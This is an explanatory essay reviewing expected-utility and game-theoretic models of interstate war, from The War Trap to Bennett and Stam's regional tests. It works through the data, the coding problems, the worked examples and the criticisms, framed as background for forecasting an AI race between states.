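# What the Track Record of Expected-Utility Models of War Implies for Forecasting an AI Race Between States

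## What is an expected-utility model of war, and what counts as a test of one?

An expected-utility model of war treats the decision to fight as a gamble that a government weighs up in advance. Expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Under the model, war is possible only if fighting has a higher expected utility than staying at peace. *An Expected Utility Theory of International Conflict* (Bueno de Mesquita, 1980) set out an early theory of this kind, and his book *The War Trap* followed in 1981. He argued that states start wars and serious disputes only when they expect to gain by them. He drew some less obvious conclusions from this, for example that serious conflict is likelier between very close allies than between enemies. Political scientists have since revised the theory, replaced large parts of it and tested the revised versions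 against two centuries of conflict data.

The track record of expected-utility models of war bears on several current forecasts of how the United States and China will compete over advanced AI. These forecasts rest on the same assumption, that each government compares the likely results of its options and picks the best one. Some concern how fast each side will build and how much safety it will give up, and others concern whether one side would use force to stop the other. Nobody can check these forecasts against outcomes yet, because no race of this kind between states has run its course. There have been many wars, however, and researchers have spent more than forty years studying how well the assumption predicts what states do in them.

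### The rule, with numbers

Suppose a government is deciding whether to attack a neighbour, and write P for its probability of winning. The basic rule is that the state may fight if

P × (value of winning) + (1 − P) × (value of losing) > value of not fighting

The three values can be on any scale, as long as it is the same one. Suppose winning is worth 0.8 to the state, losing is worth −1 and peace is worth 0. With P = 0.6, the left side is 0.48 − 0.40 = +0.08, so the state may fight. With P = 0.5, it is 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10, so the state should stay at peace. The break-even point is about P = 0.56. A government that put its chances at 60% when they were really 50% would therefore start a war that the rule, with the correct P, forbids. A researcher who made the same mistake about P would get the government's choice wrong.

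Errors in the other terms have similar effects. If P stays at 0.6 but the value of winning drops from 0.8 to 0.6, the total falls from +0.08 to −0.04. If P is 0.5 and peace is worth −0.15 instead of 0, perhaps because the government expects its neighbour to grow stronger and press it for concessions, then fighting, at −0.10, is better than peace. The case for a preventive attack, one meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger, depends heavily on the value of peace, which is probably the hardest of the three values to measure.

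Slantchev's (2014) lecture notes, *Rationalist Theories of War*, use a simpler version. Two states dispute a territory of size 1, and the winner of a war takes all of it. A state with a 0.45 chance of winning can expect 0.45 of the territory on average, minus the cost of fighting. If that cost is 0.10, war is worth 0.35 to the state, so it should prefer any peaceful division that leaves it with more than 0.35 of the territory.

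By the same calculation, the opponent, who wins with probability 0.55 and faces the same cost, values war at 0.45. Together the two sides expect 0.80 from fighting over something worth 1, so some divisions of the territory must suit both of them better than war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) used this point to object to explanations that stop at positive expected utility. Showing that a leader thought war was a worthwhile gamble does not explain why the two sides failed to strike a deal beforehand.

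Bueno de Mesquita explains in *Foreign Policy Analysis and Rational Choice Models* that "rational" means only that decision-makers choose what they believe will turn out best for them, given the constraints they face. The assumption does not specify their goals, which might be national security, personal wealth, survival in office or even a place in heaven. People who choose rationally at every step can still end up with the outcome they like least. The assumption also does not require treating a state as a unitary actor (one decision-maker with one set of preferences), although the simplest models do.

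This flexibility makes testing harder, because a researcher who decides what a government wanted after seeing what it did can fit nearly any war to the rule. A real test must measure P and the values by the same procedure in every case, regardless of what happened. In *The War Trap*, Bueno de Mesquita inferred how far two governments disagreed from how little their military alliances had in common, a method that Entropic Thoughts' *War – What is it Good For?* describes in plain terms. But a test that relies on such indirect measures may no longer test the theory. Wagner (1984), in *War and Expected-Utility Theory*, argued that the version Bueno de Mesquita tested looked more like a different theory, one that Bueno de Mesquita claimed to have discredited.

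### The data

Much of the testing uses data from the Correlates of War Project, a long-running academic effort, begun by David Singer and Mel Small, to list and measure wars since 1816. Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War* defines a war as sustained combat between organized armed forces that kills at least 1,000 people in battle within twelve months. A state counts as taking part in an inter-state war if it loses at least 100 people or has at least 1,000 armed personnel in active combat. The list in the project's *COW War Data, 1816 – 2007* applies these thresholds up to 2007.

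Wars between states are rare, so researchers often study the larger set of militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, whether or not war follows. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers such disputes from 1816 to 2014.

Lists of wars and disputes leave out the occasions on which nothing happened, so they cannot show whether a supposed cause of war is just as common in peacetime. Researchers usually address this by counting dyad-years, each of which is one pair of states observed in one year. A world of 200 states has 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs, and therefore that many dyad-years in each calendar year, almost all of them peaceful. Lake and Wan (2025) note in *Paradigm Shift* that most earlier studies had looked at the wars that did occur, and that the rarity of war became clear only once analysts counted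 every pair that could have fought. The base rate of an event is how often it occurs among all the cases in which it could have occurred.

Dividing disputes into pairs of states takes some judgment. The Project splits the roughly 300 disputes of 1993 to 2001 into more than 500 pairwise disputes. In a war with many participants, a state that joined on the defending side can count as the initiator against one of the attacker's allies. One large war can also produce dozens of pairs that result from the same few decisions, so a statistical method that treats the pairs as independent will overstate the evidence.

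The initiator, the state coded as starting a dispute or war, can be hard to identify. In *Is War Rational?*, Lindley and Schildkraut compared three codings across 79 wars. In the Project's war data, the initiator is the side that made the first attack in strength. Its dispute data record the state that took the first militarized action and, separately, the state that wanted to overturn the status quo. The first-attack and first-action codings disagree in 22 of the 79 wars. Under the first-action rule, Poland is the initiator of the Second World War. The choice of data also affects how often initiators won, which was 62% of their wars when both the initiator and the outcome come from the war data, and 46% when both come from the dispute data.

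Nobody can directly observe P, the chance of winning, so researchers commonly use the capability ratio instead, which is one state's share of a pair's combined military, industrial and population resources. The ratio is based on an index in the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*. The index averages a state's shares of the world total in a given year for six components: military expenditure, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, urban population and total population. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the highest on record is that of the United States in 1945, according to the documentation of peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, a software tool for these data. The ratio for a pair is one state's score divided by the sum of the two, so a state scoring 0.15 against a rival scoring 0.05 has a ratio of 0.75, or a three-to-one advantage.

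This ratio is hard to measure accurately, apart from the question of how well it tracks who wins. Lindley and Schildkraut found no figures for military spending or personnel, for one side or the other, in 32 of their 79 wars. The Project warns that data quality varies greatly between states and years. It once corrected a typing error that had put Russia's military personnel for 2000 at 15,200 instead of 1,004, and the correction cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05. Against a hypothetical rival that scores 0.05, Russia's ratio is 0.69 with the wrong figure and 0.50 with the right one. If the ratio stands in for P in the example above, the expected utility of war is +0.24 with the typo and −0.10 without it.

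Few errors are that large, but they are common enough that a team whose work appears in the University of Alabama's *Correlates of War Militarized Interstate Dataset* began by correcting the Project's dispute data and ended up building its own. The Project also revises its files, and for one update it investigated reports about nearly 150 disputes and changed 74 of them. The data are still useful, and much of the noise may cancel out in averages over thousands of dyad-years. The errors matter more for anyone applying the rule to one pair of states in one year.

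### Four claims a test can support

When researchers report that the evidence supports an expected-utility theory, they may have any of four claims in mind.

| Claim | What the researcher compares | A result too easy to count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A condition is necessary for war | The wars that happened, to see how many met the condition | Success for a condition that nearly all states meet anyway |
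| A variable correlates with war | All dyad-years, to see whether war is more common where the variable is high | A tiny difference that is detectable only because the sample is huge |
| A model identifies which side starts | The two sides of each war | Half right, the same as a coin |
| A model predicts unseen cases | Forecasts and outcomes for cases that played no part in fitting the model | High accuracy from answering "peace" every time |

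An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose that 100,000 dyad-years contain 50 wars, that at least one side has a positive expected utility for war in 30,000 of the dyad-years, and that 45 of the wars fall among those. Positive expected utility is then close to a necessary condition for war, since 90% of the wars meet it and only 30% of all dyad-years do. It is also strongly correlated with war, which breaks out in 0.15% of the dyad-years that meet the condition and in about 0.007% of the rest, a ratio of 21 to 1.

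The condition is still a poor forecast, because anyone who predicted war wherever it held would be wrong 29,955 times out of 30,000. The numbers also don't show which government attacked. If both governments had positive expected utility in 40 of the 45 wars, the rule would identify a single attacker in only five.

A factor can correlate with war without being necessary for it. Wars are more common between neighbours than between distant states, but powerful states also fight far from home. Similarly, a model might correctly name the attacker in nine wars out of ten and still not help forecast whether a war will happen, because it applies only once a war is known to be coming. In 1980, Bueno de Mesquita described his conditions as necessary but not sufficient for serious conflict. A good score on a necessary condition therefore doesn't show that his theory can forecast wars, and he didn't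 claim that it could.

A researcher fits a statistical model by adjusting its parameters until it matches the data as closely as possible. Some of that match is due to chance, because the parameters also fit accidents of the particular sample. Cranmer and Desmarais (2016), in *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?*, therefore distinguish in-sample prediction, which scores the model on the cases used to set its parameters, from out-of-sample prediction, which scores it on other cases. Researchers typically set aside a random 30 to 50% of the data, fit the model on the rest and then score it on the part set aside.

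Political scientists rarely tested their models on data not used to fit them. Searching political science journals since 2005, Cranmer and Desmarais found 283 articles that mentioned cross-validation or out-of-sample work, against 3,151 that mentioned logistic regression, a standard method for measuring association. The search is crude, but the search terms alone are unlikely to explain a gap of eleven to one. In their trial on the start of serious conflicts between states, many of the field's best-established variables added little to predictive accuracy.

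Even a random split is an easier test than real forecasting. It can put France and Germany in 1913 among the cases used to fit the model and the same pair in 1914 among the cases used to score it, whereas a forecaster has only past data. A fairer test of forecasting is to fit the model on the years up to some date and score it on the years after.

Prediction may also have a limit that better data will not remove. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) starts from the idea that governments fight because each has private information about its own strength or resolve. If researchers could see what would tip a crisis into war, the governments generally could too, and they would settle on terms that reflected it. So the deciding factor must be something neither can observe beforehand. Gartzke concludes that researchers may get good at telling which states are likely to reach a crisis, but will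 probably do little better than chance at guessing which crises become wars.

This theoretical argument is only as strong as its premise that private information lies behind most wars. The main rival explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal both sides would accept now fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. The standard cause is an expected shift in power, which outsiders can sometimes see coming. Gartzke sets such wars aside as intense but relatively rare. He asserts this without counting them.

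## Did the first expected-utility theory identify who starts wars?

Bueno de Mesquita's *The War Trap* did fairly well at telling attackers from targets in wars that broke out, but badly at predicting which pairs of states would fight. Both results come from one score he calculated for a state against a possible opponent, which is positive when the state could expect to gain by attacking. He based it on records of alliances, national resources and distances, so he didn't need to know what any government was thinking.

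### Building the score

Bueno de Mesquita first needed a measure of what a government stood to win or lose. He reasoned that states tend to ally with states whose policies they agree with, so he correlated the alliances of each pair of states, which gives a number between −1 (opposite commitments) and +1 (identical ones). Penn State's *Collaborative Research on the Expected Utility Theory of War* describes the EUGene program, which computes such scores for all states from 1816 onwards using a rank correlation known as tau-b.

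He then assumed, as Entropic Thoughts explains, that the winner of a war could make the loser adopt all of the winner's alliances. If the similarity between two states is s, a victory raises it to 1, so the winner gains 1 − s and the loser loses the same amount.

Bueno de Mesquita calculated the chance of winning, P, from the two states' capability scores, reducing the attacker's score with distance. He measured distance from the attacker's centre of power, usually the landmass that contains its capital, to the closest point of the other state. Without the rule about the capital, Britain's empire would have made it a neighbour of nearly every country in 1900.

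An invented example shows how these pieces fit together. State A has a capability score of 0.10 at home, and distance cuts this to 0.06 by the time its forces reach state B, which has 0.04. A's chance of winning is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.6. If the two states' alliances correlate at 0.2, winning is worth +0.8 to A and losing −0.8, so its expected utility is

0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.8 = +0.16

A may therefore attack. If B were farther away, so that A could use only 0.03 against it, P would fall to 0.43 and A's score would fall to −0.11.

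Because the gain from winning equals the loss from losing, the calculation for two states simplifies to (2P − 1) × (1 − s). The second factor is never negative, so the sign of the score depends only on whether P is above one half. Alliances therefore affect how much a war is worth, but not whether it is worth fighting, unless other states enter the calculation.

Third parties can change the sign of A's score. Suppose state C could deliver 0.05 to the battlefield. If it helps B, A's chance of winning drops to 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4 and its score to −0.16. If it helps A, the score rises to +0.37. In the theory, C chooses a side by what it would gain from each outcome, and a treaty with A or B doesn't oblige it to do anything. The book instead adds separate terms for third parties to the main one, but the effect is similar.

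Bueno de Mesquita showed in 1980 that under these rules a weak state without allies cannot rationally attack a stronger one that also has none, because its probability of winning, P, is below one half. The weak state might be able to attack a strong one that does expect help from allies, because an alliance can also create enemies. The book's example, according to Entropic Thoughts, is the Crimean War, which the outside powers fought more to oppose Russia than to help Turkey. By the same reasoning, a promise to defend a threatened state is credible only if the state making it would itself gain by fighting the attacker.

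### What the theory claims and how it scored

Under the theory, a state starts a war or serious dispute only if its score is positive, though a positive score does not mean it will. A target with a slightly negative score may fight back in the hope of better terms, while one with a very negative score should look for a way to concede.

According to figures that Entropic Thoughts takes from the book, 76% of initiators and 14% of non-initiators had a positive score. The site also reports that the initiator is the side with the positive score 85% of the time, which a reader could easily mistake for the share of initiators with a positive score. The 85% is the site's own calculation of the probability that a state on one side of a war was the initiator, given that it had a positive score. The rounded figures give 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.14), or 84%.

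A more useful number is how often an analyst could identify the attacker from the scores across all the wars. Suppose the analyst picks the side with the positive score, and tosses a coin when both sides or neither have one. If the 14% refers to the targets in those wars, as the site takes it to, the analyst would be right in 81% of them, compared with 50% for coin-tossing alone. This is a good result for such crude measures, although it is second-hand and covers only wars that took place.

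The figures fit the strict claim less well. If 76% of initiators had a positive score, the other 24% started a war without meeting a supposedly necessary condition. Measurement error may explain many of these cases, since a small mistake about P can flip the score's sign, but it could equally have given some initiators a positive score by accident. In a footnote to *War and Expected-Utility Theory*, Wagner counted ten cases in which the reported score was zero to three decimal places, with only a plus or minus sign to show whether it was positive or negative.

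The score's usefulness for forecasting depends on how common positive scores are among states that don't go to war. Entropic Thoughts puts the chance that a random pair has a negative score at 68%, without showing where the number comes from. It also gives the number of pairs among 200 states as around 4,000, when there are 19,900, which is a reason for some caution about the 68%. The 68% is still plausible, because distance weakens an attacker, which should leave fewer than half of all possible attacks with a positive score.

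If the 68% figure is right, about a third of possible attacks have a positive score. With 200 states, there are 39,800 possible attacks in any year, counting A against B and B against A separately, so about 12,700 would have a positive score. Lindley and Schildkraut put the chance that a major war between states starts in a given year at 47%. If 76% of those wars come from the positive group, each possible attack in that group has about a one in 36,000 chance per year of starting a major war, compared with one in 240,000 for the rest.

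A positive score makes the risk of war nearly seven times as high but still leaves it negligible. Someone who issued a warning for every positive score would issue 12,700 a year and be right about once every three years. The score would be a reasonable first filter before looking at evidence about which pairs of states are in a dispute. In *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, Kugler and Zagare (1990) tried to go beyond necessary conditions by combining the expected-utility framework with power transition theory, which links major war to a challenger catching up with the dominant state.

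### Wars between allies

Entropic Thoughts reports that the historical record bears out the theory's strangest prediction, that serious conflict is likelier between close allies than between enemies.

The main formula doesn't produce this prediction. With P at 0.6, a war against a close ally (s = 0.9) is worth +0.02 and one against an enemy (s = −0.5) is worth +0.30, so enemies should be the better targets. The prediction depends on how a government expects the relationship to change later. An ally at 0.9 could fall to −1, a loss of 1.9, but an enemy at −0.9 can only get worse by 0.1. A state may therefore fight to stop an ally from changing sides. The Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 fits this well, since the Hungarian government had just announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact.

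However, Wagner found serious problems in interpreting how the theory included these possible future changes. He left them out of his argument only because he thought the main part of the analysis already had enough problems. The historical pattern may also have a simpler explanation, because allies are often neighbours and neighbours fight more. To separate the effects of alliance and distance, a researcher would have to compare allied and hostile pairs that are equally far apart. Even if the finding is sound, it concerns relative risk, and nearly all allies stay at peace with each other.

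### Wagner's critique and the 1985 revision

Wagner argued that the tested version fits a rival theory better, and that the theory of conflict in *The War Trap* does not follow from the assumption that leaders maximize expected utility. If both arguments are right, the good results support something other than the claim that governments choose war by weighing its expected utility.

If the sign of the score in the two-state formula depends only on which side has more usable power, the test cannot distinguish a government that weighs gains and losses from one that simply attacks weaker neighbours. We could predict that stronger states attack weaker ones without alliance data or a theory of choice.

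There is some evidence that the full score identifies initiators better than capabilities alone. The initiating side had the greater capabilities in 49 of Lindley and Schildkraut's 79 wars (62%), before any adjustment for distance or later help from third parties. The book's figures imply about 81% for the full score. The two percentages come from different lists of wars and different rules for coding the initiator, so the gap is only suggestive, but distance and third parties do seem to help identify the initiator.

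In *The War Trap Revisited*, Bueno de Mesquita (1985) set out to correct several of the theory's deficiencies. First, the model was largely zero-sum. In the example above, the war is worth +0.16 to A and −0.16 to B, so the two governments can never both expect to gain from it if they agree about P. Second, the old formula tended to treat a unit of one government's utility as equal to a unit of another's, which has no clear meaning. The revision largely removed the first problem and dealt with the second.

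The revised model also included attitudes to risk, represented by the curvature of each state's utility function. Two governments facing the same odds may choose differently because one of them dislikes gambling. A state willing to take risks may attack when its chance of winning is below one half. Bueno de Mesquita reproduced several of his earlier results with the new model and annual capabilities data. He reported that the model explained a substantial part of why some threats escalate and others end peacefully.

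Measuring a government's attitude to risk turned out to be difficult. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, describes how the method works. For each set of policies a state could adopt, the researcher adds up the expected utility that every other state would get from attacking it, and this sum is the state's insecurity. If insecurity could range from 2 to 10 and the state's actual policies put it at 4, the state is close to the safe end and counts as risk-averse.

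O'Neill objects that a state may be near the minimum through luck. Its preferred allies may happen to be the ones that make it safe, in which case researchers can't infer its attitude toward risk from its position. This seems right to me as a general worry, and it means that if the risk score correlates with war, researchers cannot tell what the correlation shows.

He makes a similar criticism of the original theory, which placed losing a war, the status quo and winning at equal distances along a line and inferred a state's risk attitude from the shape of its utility across them. A state that values the three at 0, 0.6 and 1 counts as risk-averse because the middle value is above the halfway point of 0.5. But an analyst could split losing into "losing badly", "losing" and "losing indecisively", which would make "losing indecisively" the middle outcome. If its value is low enough, the analyst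 would then classify the same state as risk-seeking, even though its preferences haven't changed.

In *Reason and War*, Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman (1986) addressed other gaps in the 1985 revision. They estimated the value of leaving existing policies unchallenged (the "value of not fighting" in the basic rule), represented the costs of conflict more fully, and reworked how third parties choose. Their most useful change for forecasting was to replace the yes-or-no condition with a probability of escalation that rises with leaders' expected gains. Among European disputes from 1816 to 1970, the new version was significantly better at distinguishing those that became wars from those that did not. They later developed a game-theoretic version in the book *War and Reason*.

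Bueno de Mesquita defended his theory against critics mainly by arguing that it was more progressive than the alternatives, a standard he took from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. In *The Expected Utility Theory of Conflict*, Simowitz and Price (1990) concluded that he had applied the standard incompletely and that the standard itself was flawed. They thought the theory was worth developing further but found it no more progressive than its rivals.

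### Do the states that start wars win them?

Bueno de Mesquita argued that if governments calculate before attacking, the ones that attack should usually win. He found that the initiator won 42 of 58 wars between states from 1815 to 1974 (72%), and took this as a sign that governments start wars on purpose.

Lindley and Schildkraut repeated the check on 79 wars from 1815 to 1991. They mainly counted the state that wanted to change the status quo as the initiator, and they averaged two codings of who won. Initiators won 55% of the time overall, but much less often in recent wars.

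| Period | Wars | Initiator won | Initiator lost | Tie or other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| 1901–1991 | 47 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 1946–1991 | 23 | 33% | 39% | 28% |

The last row is a subset of the one before it. In their discussion, Lindley and Schildkraut refer to a 67% loss rate for initiators since 1945, but that figure includes ties and unclear outcomes. Initiators lost 39% of these wars.

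In a sample of 23 wars, it matters a good deal which state is coded as the initiator. Egypt is listed as the initiator against Israel in 1956 and, with Jordan and Syria, in 1967, although Israel made the first attack in strength both times and won. North Vietnam is listed as the initiator of the Vietnam War, but under the first-attack rule it would be the United States. Under that rule, initiators won nine of the 23 wars, or 39%, which is a little better than 33% but still far below the nineteenth-century rate. Lindley and Schildkraut found a decline after 1900 under every combination of codings they tried, so I think the drop is real for this list of wars.

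The drop is less clear for the most powerful states. Lindley and Schildkraut cite a study by Wang and Ray of wars involving great powers since 1495, which found that initiators won 74% of the time in the nineteenth century and 67% in the twentieth. In each of the three centuries before that, they won between 52% and 56% of the time. This record looks more like a long improvement followed by a small dip.

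The results also provide a check on P. If the capability ratio estimated the chance of winning well, states with at least three-quarters of the combined capabilities should win at least 75% of their wars. Lindley and Schildkraut found that such initiators won 62% of 38 wars, and only 42% of those since 1945. Initiators with a smaller advantage did slightly worse than initiators weaker than their targets.

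Third parties account for part of the shortfall. The strongest initiators won 72% of the wars that nobody joined later, but two of the eight that somebody did. Initiators of any strength won two of the nine wars in which another state joined the target's side. The samples are small, but they support Bueno de Mesquita's decision to include third parties and suggest that governments often misjudge who will join.

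Lindley and Schildkraut conclude that miscalculation and misperception have come to dominate decisions for war. But a state can rationally start a war it expects to lose, and they give Egypt in 1973 as an example. Many historians think that Anwar Sadat knew he could not defeat Israel militarily and attacked to create international pressure for the return of the territory Egypt had lost in 1967. Egypt later recovered the Sinai by treaty. One coding records the war as a loss for the initiator and the other as a stalemate, so it lowers the win rate.

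They answer that Sadat would still have preferred to win, and that nobody has argued that initiators increasingly prefer losing. This is true, but a state can prefer victory to defeat and still attack when defeat is likely, as long as victory is valuable enough or defeat does little enough harm. If winning is worth 1, losing −0.2 and peace 0, attacking is worthwhile when the chance of winning is above 17%. A government with these values could lose four wars out of five without having made a mistake. Fey and Ramsay make the related point that war is uncertain, so leaders have to act on expectations, and a single defeat is weak evidence about whether those expectations were reasonable.

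This defence is hard to apply to the 1981 version of the theory, because in its two-state formula the loss from defeat equals the gain from victory. The break-even chance of winning is therefore always one half, and initiators that judged their chances correctly should win most of their wars. The 1985 version allows for a lower win rate, since a state that accepts risk may attack at worse odds. But that flexibility also makes win rates much weaker evidence for or against the theory. Bueno de Mesquita's 72% win rate is good evidence that governments calculate only if a fall to 33% would count against that claim.

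The reply explains the decline only if initiators' aims or alternatives also changed after 1900, and neither side has measured these. Lindley and Schildkraut accept that the question is empirical and that both explanations may be partly right. They also found that initiators that lost suffered between 3.3 and 4.1 times as many casualties as initiators that won, which makes it less plausible that states generally started losing wars because defeat would do them little harm. Mann, in *Explaining the Irrationality of War*, questions the assumption of careful calculation in a different way, through a historical survey from ancient Rome to the twenty-first century.

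*The War Trap* suggests another explanation for the fall in initiators' win rate. A target with a very negative score should concede before any fighting starts, so its case never enters a list of wars. If more of these easy targets gave way after 1945, the remaining wars would have been harder to win, and initiators would have won less often even if governments were calculating as well as before. Lindley and Schildkraut counted only wars, so their data can't distinguish this explanation from miscalculation. Telling them apart would also require data on threats that succeeded without war.

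## Did the game-theoretic version work outside Europe?

The game-theoretic version fitted Europe reasonably well, and the Middle East and Asia somewhat less well. In the Americas and sub-Saharan Africa, conflict was rarer where the model predicted war than where it didn't. Political scientists disagree about why, and some doubt that the European result was as good as it looked.

The game-theoretic version comes from Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's *War and Reason* (1992). In this newer model, both governments make choices, each anticipating the other's reply, and one may give way.

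### The international interaction game

Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman called their model the international interaction game. According to Gilligan's review of *War and Reason*, chance decides which state moves first, and each state can make a demand on the other. If neither does, the status quo continues. A state that accepts the other's demand without making its own has acquiesced. If both make demands, the dispute becomes a crisis in which either can use force. They negotiate if neither uses force and go to war if both do. If only one uses force, the other capitulates.

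Acquiescence, capitulation and war each come in two forms, depending on which state gives in or strikes first, bringing the total number of outcomes to eight. An analyst predicts the outcome by working backwards from the last decision. The values below are invented.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status quo continues | −0.3 | 0 |
| B acquiesces to A's demand | 0.6 | −0.5 |
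| A acquiesces to B's demand | −0.35 | 0.7 |
| Negotiation | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A attacks and B capitulates | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| B attacks and A capitulates | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| War begun by A | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| War begun by B | −0.5 | −0.1 |

Suppose both states have made demands and A must decide whether to attack. If it does, B prefers fighting back (−0.3) to capitulating (−0.6), so A gets −0.2. If A holds back, B can attack, knowing that A would rather capitulate (−0.4) than fight after B has struck first (−0.5). Attacking is worth 0.6 to B, twice as much as negotiating, so B will attack and A will get −0.4. Since −0.2 is better than −0.4, A attacks first.

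B prefers that war (−0.3) to acquiescing (−0.5), so it answers A's demand with its own. If A makes no demand, A gets −0.3 or less, unless the dispute leads to the same war anyway. Neither government could do better by changing its own choice alone, so these choices form an equilibrium. The predicted outcome is a war begun by A.

Both governments value negotiation at 0.3 and every war below zero, and each knows this about the other. They fight because B can't credibly promise not to attack if A holds back, which is a commitment problem. In *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?*, a critique of formal theory in security studies, Walt (1999) called many of the book's results trivial, including the claim that two states do not fight if both would rather talk and both know it. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow replied in *Sorting Through the Wealth of Notions* (1999) that he had misread the book. The game assumes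 that every state prefers talking to war and that every state knows this, but wars still occur in it.

The example also shows why a state might attack out of weakness, since A strikes first only because it could not cope with being struck. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman derived a related prediction, which they called the pacific dove hypothesis. It holds that when states are unsure of each other's intentions, weak and very peace-loving states are especially likely to answer threats by attacking. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow report that the evidence is consistent with this hypothesis.

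Gilligan doubts two of the book's assumptions. The first is that war and negotiation have the same expected benefits before costs, so negotiation is always better because war costs more. He thinks a weak state may sometimes expect more from fighting, particularly if it questions the stronger side's resolve, and gives the Confederate attack on Fort Sumter and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor as possible examples. The second is that a government suffers more politically at home for starting a fight when it is more likely to win. Russett (1995) writes in *Processes of Dyadic Choice for War and Peace* that this assumption rests on people's dislike of bullying weaker countries, and he finds that reasoning poorly defended given how much depends on it.

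### From historical records to a prediction

To apply the game to a real pair of states, a researcher needs values like those in the table for each side. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman kept the alliance measure from the earlier theory and adjusted it for attitudes to risk. Russett notes that they called the alliance measure crude.

Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman built two versions of the game and found that the one with domestic politics matched history better. In that version, using force also hurts leaders politically at home, while in the other only the international situation constrains them.

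The theory gives a set of conditions for each outcome, and the researcher checks which set a pair of states meets. For example, B acquiesces if a crisis would end with B capitulating or with A starting a war, and B would rather accept A's demand than fight that war. In the table above, B prefers the war, so the game does not predict acquiescence.

Walt points out that Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman had no measures for some of the terms in these conditions. A case they coded as consistent with one outcome may therefore have been equally consistent with several others, so nobody can tell from the published tests how many predictions were correct.

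### The European test

Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman tested the predictions on 707 cases, each a pair of European states in one year between 1816 and 1970. According to Walt, 469 of these were disputes, and the other 238 were pairs drawn at random to represent the times when nothing happened. Disputes made up two-thirds of the sample, though they are rare when every pair of states is counted in every year. A sample like this can show whether war is more common where the game predicts it, but it is much less useful for estimating how many false alarms the game would raise among peaceful pairs.

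Walt thinks the scoring made the model look better than it was, though he writes that the results look like an overwhelming success at first glance. For most hypotheses, Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman drew up a two-by-two table of whether the model predicted a given outcome and whether that outcome occurred. In the table for acquiescence by B, there are 442 cases in which the model did not predict acquiescence and it did not occur. Many of these may be real successes, but the same count would include any case in which the model predicted capitulation and the two states negotiated.

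For example, someone guessing at random among eight equally common outcomes would be right 12.5% of the time. In the table for any single outcome, however, 1/64 of cases would be correct "yes" predictions and 49/64 correct "no" predictions, so 78% would count as right. A significance test would still show that the guesses carry no information, so the book's tables do contain some evidence, but the share of correct cells isn't a good guide to how much.

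Walt argues that some of the book's case studies contradict the model. In the Fashoda crisis of 1898, France withdrew from a confrontation with Britain over the upper Nile. The model explains this by assuming that France preferred giving in to fighting. The book's only evidence about French preferences is the foreign minister's remark that "war is preferable to national dishonor". Walt accepts that the minister was probably bluffing.

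He has a stronger objection to the Cyprus case. In the model, a democracy may attack an autocracy first because it fears the autocracy will exploit its reluctance to fight. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman used this to explain why democratic Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974 but not in 1967. But Greece was a military dictatorship during both crises, so they treated the dictatorship as facing constraints more like a democracy's. A case can't test the model if researchers can recode a government's type after seeing the result.

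Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow answer that the case studies only illustrate the logic and that the evidence is statistical. That describes the book's method fairly, but it means the whole argument depends on the 707 cases.

Russett also disputed the older finding that allies fight each other more often than chance would suggest, which Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman claimed to explain. He cited work by Stuart Bremer, and by himself and Zeev Maoz, showing that allies are less likely to fight once the analysis includes proper controls. This casts doubt on one of the best-known successes of *The War Trap*.

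### Tests on the whole world

*A Universal Test of an Expected Utility Theory of War* (Bennett and Stam, 2000) extended the test to the entire state system from 1816 to 1984. Bennett and Stam computed the equilibria for the domestic version of the game. They then used a multinomial logit, a regression that estimates how each variable changes the odds of several outcomes, and found that the equilibria correlated with what states did even when they controlled for other causes of conflict.

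The relationship was less clear across all pairs of states than across "politically relevant" pairs, meaning neighbours and pairs that include a major power. Among all pairs, key equilibrium variables raised the odds of conflict by less. A companion article, *A Cross-Validation of Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's International Interaction Game* (2000), repeated the exercise with the original book's methods and also found clearer support for the theory among politically relevant pairs than among all pairs.

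One likely reason is that most pairs of states have nothing to fight over and no way to reach each other. The alliance measure still assigns a disagreement to pairs such as Paraguay and Mongolia, so the game treats them as possible opponents. The game is therefore more useful for judging pairs that already have some reason for conflict than for finding likely wars among all pairs of states.

### Where the game failed

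In *The Behavioral Origins of War* (2004), Bennett and Stam compared the game with many other theories of the causes of war and checked how reliable the results were across regions and periods. Schrodt (2004), reviewing the book, thought it might be the last important one in a line of statistical research that began in the 1930s.

Phil Arena, a political scientist, summarised the results for the game on the blog Duck of Minerva. Other variables predicted behaviour better than those from the game. The game's predictions were reasonably good in Europe and somewhat less good in the Middle East and Asia. In the Americas and sub-Saharan Africa, conflict was less common when the game predicted war than when it did not, so reversing its predictions would have given better forecasts there.

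The 2000 and 2004 results are compatible, because the relationship can be positive on average worldwide but reversed in some regions. The 1992 test included only European states, so it could not have detected such regional differences.

Bennett and Stam concluded that the game assumes distinctly Western preferences. They suggested that leaders elsewhere want different things, not that they are less rational. Arena objected that one of the two problem regions is the Western hemisphere. He also questioned the inference itself, because a researcher can infer players' preferences from their moves only if she knows which game they are playing. Bennett and Stam's explanation therefore assumes that leaders everywhere were playing the international interaction game, which is what is in doubt.

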